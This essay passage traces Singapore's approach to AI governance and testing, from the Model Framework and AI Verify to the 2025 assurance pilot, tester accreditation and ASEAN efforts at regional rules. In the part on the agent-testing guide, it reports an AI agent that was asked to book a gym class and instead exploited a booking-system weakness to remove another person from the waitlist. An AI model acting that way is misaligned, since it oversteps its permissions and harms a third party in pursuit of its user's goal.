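Trade secrets may also be a temporary obstacle. Later in the same talk, Yeong described privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people compute with data they cannot see. One use he gave was measuring an AI system's performance on a confidential dataset. If outsiders can test a model without either side revealing its secrets, confidentiality becomes a weaker reason for self-testing. In 2022 most companies were still some way from being able to do this, and the regulator was offering to pay up to half the cost of trial projects.

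### What a working group asked for in 2019

The Non-Profit Working Group on AI's *Response to the PDPC's "A Proposed Model AI Governance Framework"* (2019) contained much of the objection before Singapore had any tests. Data scientists, AI researchers, academics and members of two non-profit organisations sent it to the regulator on 26 June 2019. They supported the first edition of the Model Framework and had spent three months reviewing it, in many places paragraph by paragraph.

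They mainly complained that its principles were too vague to measure. Almost any technology could count as "human-centric", they wrote, including advertising that uses detailed knowledge of smokers' preferences to sell them cigarettes. They wanted a clearer definition of fairness, and metrics that companies would track over time. They also warned about proxies, facts that stand in for a sensitive attribute. In Singapore, language can be a proxy for race, so a model that isn't given an applicant's race may still discriminate by race.

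Several of their proposals would have left less of the judging to companies. Companies could disclose their results on demographic bias to the public or the government, much as they already reported packaging figures to the National Environment Agency. Members of the public could query part of a system and test it for fairness themselves. The framework could name events that might lead to an audit, such as a system beginning to "grossly privilege one demographic group over another". The Non-Profit Working Group on AI also noticed that the framework's acknowledgements listed only corporations and trade organisations, and suggested consulting academics, civil society and perhaps citizen juries.

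They also doubted that many companies would volunteer. Careful testing takes time and money, so a company that sees its rivals skipping it and rushing to market has a reason to skip it too. This is a serious problem for Yeong's approach, which depended on wide adoption.

The second edition, seven months later, seems to have met the group's requests only in part. In the outline Yeong presented in Hong Kong, a chapter on human involvement replaces the one on choosing a "decision-making model", which is close to what the group wanted. The outline also adds robustness to explainability and repeatability, and mentions auditability "for certain scenarios". But the guiding principles are still "fair" and "human-centric" without further definition, and the feedback he credits came from more than 60 companies. The outline doesn't mention publishing bias results or triggers for an audit, though it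 is a single slide and could easily have omitted them. AI Verify later supplied the metrics, but the company still decided who would see the results.

### Testing since 2022

Yeong moderated an industry showcase at Asia Tech x Singapore on 1 June 2022. The event's programme, *ATxAI 2022* (2022), lists "How can we validate companies' claims about their AI systems?" among the questions for the panel. The speakers came from Meta, the banks DBS and Standard Chartered, and X0PA.AI, which makes hiring software. The programme doesn't record their answers. All four worked for companies whose claims would need validating, and nobody on the panel represented customers or job applicants.

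At the AI Policy Summit, Yeong had said that Singapore was working towards independent testing by third parties. This testing came after he left government, when the Global AI Assurance Pilot paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms between February and May 2025. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), the tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the system, and the exercise had to consist of technical testing rather than process compliance. The pilot therefore excluded both self-testing and the documents that had filled most of AI Verify's rows.

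The participants found that deciding what to test was harder than running the tests. A summary of a colonoscopy report can score well on a general measure of quality and still be useless because it leaves out the number of polyps. Thirteen of the 17 participants had trouble finding suitable test data. Most testers used only a few hundred test cases, which is enough to find common faults but not rare ones. With 300 cases, the chance of seeing a fault that affects one answer in a thousand is only about one in four.

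The report lists inaccuracy as a risk for 15 applications and unfair bias for only five. One of the five was a real hiring tool from Mind Interview, a Taiwanese company. AI Verify Foundation's *Fairly AI x Mind* (2025) describes how the tester, Fairly AI, created fictional candidates of different sexes and races, gave them identical interview answers and compared their scores. This test fits the definition of fairness Yeong gave in Hong Kong. But the standard came from outside the company. It was an American rule of thumb that the lower group's result should be at least 80% of the higher group's. The invented hiring model would fail this standard, because 60 is only 75% of 80.

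The case study doesn't give the real tool's score. The organisers, AI Verify Foundation and IMDA, "sought no access to the actual results" of any test in the pilot. They wanted to learn how companies test, and promising not to look at the results probably helped them recruit participants. The pilot therefore produced useful advice on testing but no public evidence that any of the 17 systems was trustworthy.

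The pilot became a permanent sandbox in July 2025, according to the OECD. It also fed into IMDA's voluntary testing guide, *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). The four risks covered in the version IMDA put out for comment in May 2025 were made-up answers, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to adversarial prompts; unfair bias was not listed separately (IMDA's *Singapore Unveils Insights from World's First Technical Testing of Real World Applications* (2025)).

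Participants in the pilot asked for standards under which two testers would reach the same result on the same system, and for a scheme to accredit testing firms (AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*). Singapore has since proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, meant to make results easier to compare (Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*).

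Singapore began accrediting AI testing firms in 2026. Businesses had struggled to find capable testers because there was no clear definition of a qualified one, according to *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), an article on the Economic Development Board's website. On 14 October IMDA named the first five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five had been testers in the 2025 pilot. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reports that accreditation lasts a year and recognises specific testing skills, so it doesn't qualify a firm to test every kind of AI.

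Accreditation makes it harder for a company to pass by hiring an incompetent tester, but it does not define what counts as passing. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* warns that a test covers only an agreed set of risks at one point in time, and that the organisation buying the test remains responsible for deciding which risks to accept. An accredited firm could find the 20-point gap in the invented hiring model, report it accurately and leave the company to decide whether to accept it, as AI Verify did in 2022.

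On the same day, IMDA released a guide for testing AI agents. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, reports that testers look at both an agent's result and how the agent reached it: which tools it used, what information it opened and whether it kept to its permissions. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, described an agent in Australia that someone had asked to book a gym class. The agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. A test that checked only whether the agent had got its user a place could have missed this.

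## How a small country can shape international rules

A report from an accredited Singapore testing firm is of limited use to a company that sells across Southeast Asia if each government there requires different proof. Yeong was working on this problem before Singapore had published the Model Framework or had any tests. His approach was to write something practical early, ask foreign governments and large companies to comment on it, and then offer it for others to build on. His full argument is spread across his international appearances from 2018 to 2024, which fit together fairly well.

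Yeong doesn't talk about small states in any of these appearances. Fortune's *Agenda* for a 2024 conference in Singapore includes a session on small and medium-sized economies, but he was on a different panel. The term "small country" still fits his argument. The EU can pass a strict law and expect foreign companies to obey it because they want to sell to Europeans. Singapore has only about six million people and can't rely on the same incentive.

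### Asking for comments before the launch

In 2018, a year after his Hong Kong speech, Yeong presented the coming Model Framework at the privacy commissioners' next conference. The World Economic Forum hosted the session with IMDA and the PDPC. The other speakers were Keith Enright, Google's chief privacy officer, and Anne Toth, the forum's head of data policy. According to the announcement on the Privacy Conference 2018 website, Yeong planned to describe a "ready-to-use" framework and invite comments from the international community. The announcement doesn't show how the audience received it. Singapore didn't publish the framework until January 2019, so foreign regulators could still influence it, and people who have helped shape a text are more likely to recommend it later.

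Ministers led the launches at Davos in 2019 and 2020. At the second, Iswaran announced the new edition of the framework and its companion guide, ISAGO, in *Remarks by Minister S Iswaran at the Joint Press Conference* (2020). He appeared beside Kay Firth-Butterfield, who then led the forum's AI work and later sat on the 2023 panel that Yeong moderated. Neither Iswaran's remarks nor the official press release, IMDA's *Singapore and World Economic Forum driving AI Adoption and Innovation* (2020), mentions Yeong. His agency had written ISAGO with the forum, so he was presumably involved, but the 2018 session is better evidence of his own part in that partnership.

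IMDA reported that more than 60 organisations had contributed to ISAGO. About 15, including HSBC, Mastercard and Visa, had adopted the Model Framework or aligned their practices with it. This was a respectable start, but companies can follow voluntary guidance even if their home governments ignore it. Iswaran said that Singapore had also consulted other governments, but he did not name them.

### Shared principles, local practice

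The press release expressed the hope that Singapore's approach would become a "common global reference point". Yeong told KAS much the same in 2020 and explained why he thought the world needed one. He expected countries to converge on the same principles for AI, probably the OECD principles, which he had helped develop. But he thought each society would apply them differently. For example, how much a company must explain about its AI would depend on what people expect and on commercial and public interests.

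Two countries might both require a bank's lending model to be explainable. One might require the bank to give every rejected customer the main reasons, while the other might only require that the bank can explain the model to its regulator. The bank would then have to do different work in each country to follow the same principle.

Yeong's remedy was to provide worked examples. He said that norms "need to be evidenced in practice", and offered the Model Framework, ISAGO and the company case studies as early attempts. A small country has little say over which principles prevail, but it can be the first to publish usable guidance, which other governments may find easier to adapt than to write their own. This strategy is sensible, but it can't remove the bank's problem. If the two governments want different things from an explanation, a good Singaporean example will help only if one of them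 is willing to compromise.

Interviewers asked Yeong whether Asia could have a regional framework like the one the EU was then proposing. He replied that the comparison doesn't hold because the EU's rules come from its pursuit of a single market. But he thought neighbouring or like-minded countries could write their own framework, and he suggested that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) might start from what it had already agreed about data.

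### How it worked for personal data

A data protection law achieves little if companies can send the data to a place with no protection. Laws based on the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines therefore require companies to make sure foreign recipients protect the data to a comparable standard. In *Speech by Deputy Commissioner, Mr Yeong Zee Kin*, given to the Asia Privacy Bridge Forum on 9 September 2021, Yeong (2021) described this requirement as accountability applied to transfers. He accepted it as a legitimate reason to restrict transfers, but did not accept rules that force companies to store data inside the country, which he said restrict trade.

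Yeong wanted the free movement of data, with limited exceptions, to become a global norm. Singapore was pursuing this a few partners at a time. It had signed digital economy agreements with Chile, New Zealand and Australia, and was negotiating with South Korea and the UK. None of the first three could set global rules alone, but a clause starts to look normal once it appears in enough trade agreements.

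Companies also needed a practical way to show comparable protection. Yeong thought consent was a poor basis for regular transfers because companies often change suppliers, and they would presumably have to ask their customers again each time. He had high hopes for certification in the longer term, but the existing scheme under APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, had only nine participants. Contracts were already widely used around the world, so ASEAN started with them.

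Yeong described the state of data protection law in ASEAN at an IAPP summit in Washington on 5 April 2023. He had started at SAL four days earlier but still spoke for the regulator, and the PDPC published his text under his old title. In *Remarks by Deputy Commissioner, Mr Yeong Zee Kin* (2023), he said that three of ASEAN's ten members, Malaysia, the Philippines and Singapore, had both a general data protection law and a regulator. Thailand and Indonesia had recently passed laws and were setting up regulators. The other five were still working towards a general law or relied on rules for particular sectors.

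ASEAN began in 2016 by adopting common principles closely modelled on those of the OECD and APEC. It then produced model contractual clauses, which are ready-made contract terms that bind a foreign recipient of personal data to protect it. The clauses were available from January 2021, and all ten members recognised them. ASEAN's Data Management Framework gives companies practical guidance on protecting data. The regulators in Singapore and the Philippines confirmed that a company using the clauses meets their national rules on transfers. Yeong said ten separate sets of clauses would have caused confusion and hindered trade.

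Suppose a Singapore hotel chain hires a call centre in an ASEAN country that has no general data protection law, and sends it guests' names, phone numbers and passport details. The PDPA requires the hotel chain to make sure that the call centre protects this data to a comparable standard. Local law doesn't guarantee this, so the two companies sign the model clauses, in which the call centre promises to protect the data.

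But the call centre's managers may never have had to follow a data protection law, and may not know what they have promised to do. In that case, Yeong said, contractual promises "will be empty". So the managers use the Data Management Framework, which helps them decide that passport details need more protection than room preferences. It also recommends controls on who can open the files and ways to secure them in transit. The hotel knows from the PDPC's guidance that it has met the transfer rule.

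The great advantage of this arrangement is that the second country doesn't have to pass any law. But if an employee of the call centre sells the passport details, there may be no local data protection regulator to investigate, and the hotel may have to enforce the contract itself. A contract between two companies also doesn't stop a government from demanding the records. In 2021 Yeong listed police access to data across borders among the subjects that still needed discussion.

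### Whether AI can follow the same path

On 30 July 2024 Yeong, by then at SAL, argued that AI was likely to take the same route. He was speaking on a 20-minute panel at Fortune Brainstorm AI Singapore, moderated by Clay Chandler, Fortune's executive editor for Asia (Fortune, 2024). The video's automatic transcript doesn't name the speakers, but Chandler calls on Yeong just before his main answer, and *Can Southeast Asian countries work together to regulate AI?* (Gordon, 2024) attributes a sentence from that answer to Yeong.

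Yeong said that most Southeast Asian countries were likely to use AI systems rather than build them. ASEAN could therefore adapt the OECD principles for companies that use AI, and treat the result as a "mapping standard". He meant a shared regional text that countries can compare their own rules against, so that companies can move between them. He wanted it to help foreign companies adapt their products for Southeast Asia and local companies expand abroad.

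Comparing ten countries' rules directly with one another takes 45 comparisons, one for each pair. If each country instead shows how its rules correspond to the ASEAN text, only ten comparisons are needed. A company that already follows Malaysia's rules could see which parts of the ASEAN text it has covered and what else Thailand would require, without the two countries needing identical rules.

Data protection offered a precedent here too. Chandler recalled that EU officials had toured the region the year before to promote Europe's data protection law, without much success. One panellist, almost certainly Yeong, answered that the European Commission and ASEAN had since compared their two sets of contract clauses, so that trade could continue without either side having to adopt the other's law.

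Another panellist, apparently Gullnaz Baig, thought the whole process was too slow. Baig is executive director of the Angsana Council, a non-profit that works with start-ups and governments. She said AI companies were racing ahead and governments were "never going to keep up", still less an institution like ASEAN. She agreed that the region needed a framework but wanted partnerships between governments and companies to develop quickly alongside it. Gordon also quotes her as saying that some of the bigger markets were putting up regulatory barriers to protect their domestic market. That problem is separate from slowness, because a government that wants to keep foreign companies out has little reason to make its rules easy to compare.

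In the reply, evidently Yeong's, he called himself a "glass-half-full kind of person". He said that ASEAN was put together differently from the EU and was moving at a speed its members were comfortable with. It had built up its data protection tools gradually from the principles of 2016, and had already taken the first step on AI. The texts were voluntary, he said, but once they existed, governments felt some pressure to keep their national policies consistent with them. He urged the business people in the room to add to that pressure.

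The objection that this approach is too slow is mostly right. ASEAN took at least four years to turn its data protection principles into usable clauses, and at that pace the equivalent for AI would arrive in 2028 or later. The delay was tolerable for data protection because a promise to guard someone's passport details meant much the same in 2021 as in 2016. AI changes faster, and by January 2026 Singapore already needed separate guidance for AI agents.

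The comparison is also weak because the model clauses were useful for meeting a legal duty. The law required the hotel to show comparable protection, and the clauses were an easy way to do so. Singapore has no general AI law, so a company there has no such duty for an ASEAN text on AI to help it meet. Yeong's preference for voluntary guidance at home therefore makes his regional plan harder to complete, because regulators have less to recognise.

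### What ASEAN has done since

In February 2024, ASEAN endorsed its Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, which it called "business-friendly" (ASEAN, 2024). According to a University of Oslo seminar notice, the guide draws on many of Singapore's existing documents on AI governance. This is the best evidence that a small country can shape international rules in the way Yeong had in mind, since guidance that Singapore wrote for its own companies became part of a text for the whole region. Yeong had left government by then, so others deserve the credit for getting the guide agreed.

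The practical material followed fairly quickly. *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2026), by ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, lists an expanded guide on generative AI and a roadmap for responsible AI, both from 2025. Kao called the original guide a "baseline standard", which is close to Yeong's phrase. But he gave no example of a government comparing its own rules with the guide, which was the purpose of a mapping standard. In January 2026 ASEAN's digital ministers promised to promote "policy harmonisation" on AI, according to The Star's *Asean Digital Ministers' Meeting adopts Hanoi Declaration on digital cooperation* (2026).

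The ASEAN AI Safety Network is evidence for Baig's side of the argument. Digital ministers endorsed the project in January 2025, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety*, and national leaders adopted a declaration on it that October. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* reports that the declaration left ministers to work out how the network would operate and who would pay for it. In July 2026 Kao was still promising to establish it formally within the year. He said in the same speech that AI was moving faster than most institutions could keep up with.

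ASEAN has gone further on data than Yeong predicted. In 2024 he described its frameworks as voluntary, but on 14 November 2026 its members signed a legally binding Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which covers subjects including data flows and AI. Cepeda (2026), in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, reports that negotiations began in September 2023 and that the agreement takes effect 180 days after signing, in May 2027. Countries that are ready can go ahead with a project and let others join later. This is a practical way to keep the slowest member from delaying the rest, though companies will face uneven rules for some time. Kao had described the AI part as cooperation, so it probably imposes few firm duties.

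Banking may be where Yeong's plan for AI works first. *ASEAN banks push common Artificial Intelligence governance framework* (Magsaysay, 2026) reports that the region's banking associations agreed in November 2026 to advance a common baseline for governing AI in banks. Yeong and Baig had asked for this kind of business initiative. Banks also have regulators with real powers, and Singapore's central bank had issued its own AI guidelines a month earlier. If several central banks accepted the baseline as a way to meet their national requirements, it would do for AI roughly what the model clauses did for data.

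Some governments are more interested in having their own AI. Tech for Good Institute's *Governing AI in Southeast Asia* (2026) describes a heavy focus on "sovereign AI" and gives Thailand's model for the Thai language and culture as an example. A country can build its own model and still share rules with its neighbours, but the wish for independence could make common rules harder to agree on. *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (Baharudin, 2026) reports that Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, warned in June 2026 against a narrow view of AI sovereignty.

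Singapore's ministers now have larger ambitions than Yeong expressed in these talks. In September 2026 the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called for common rules, testing standards and possibly a new international institution to manage AI risks, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). Teo said Singapore would work to align the region's approaches to AI governance when it chairs ASEAN in 2027, and would invest more in shared governance toolkits. Its term as chair will last one year, less than a third of the time the digital economy agreement took.
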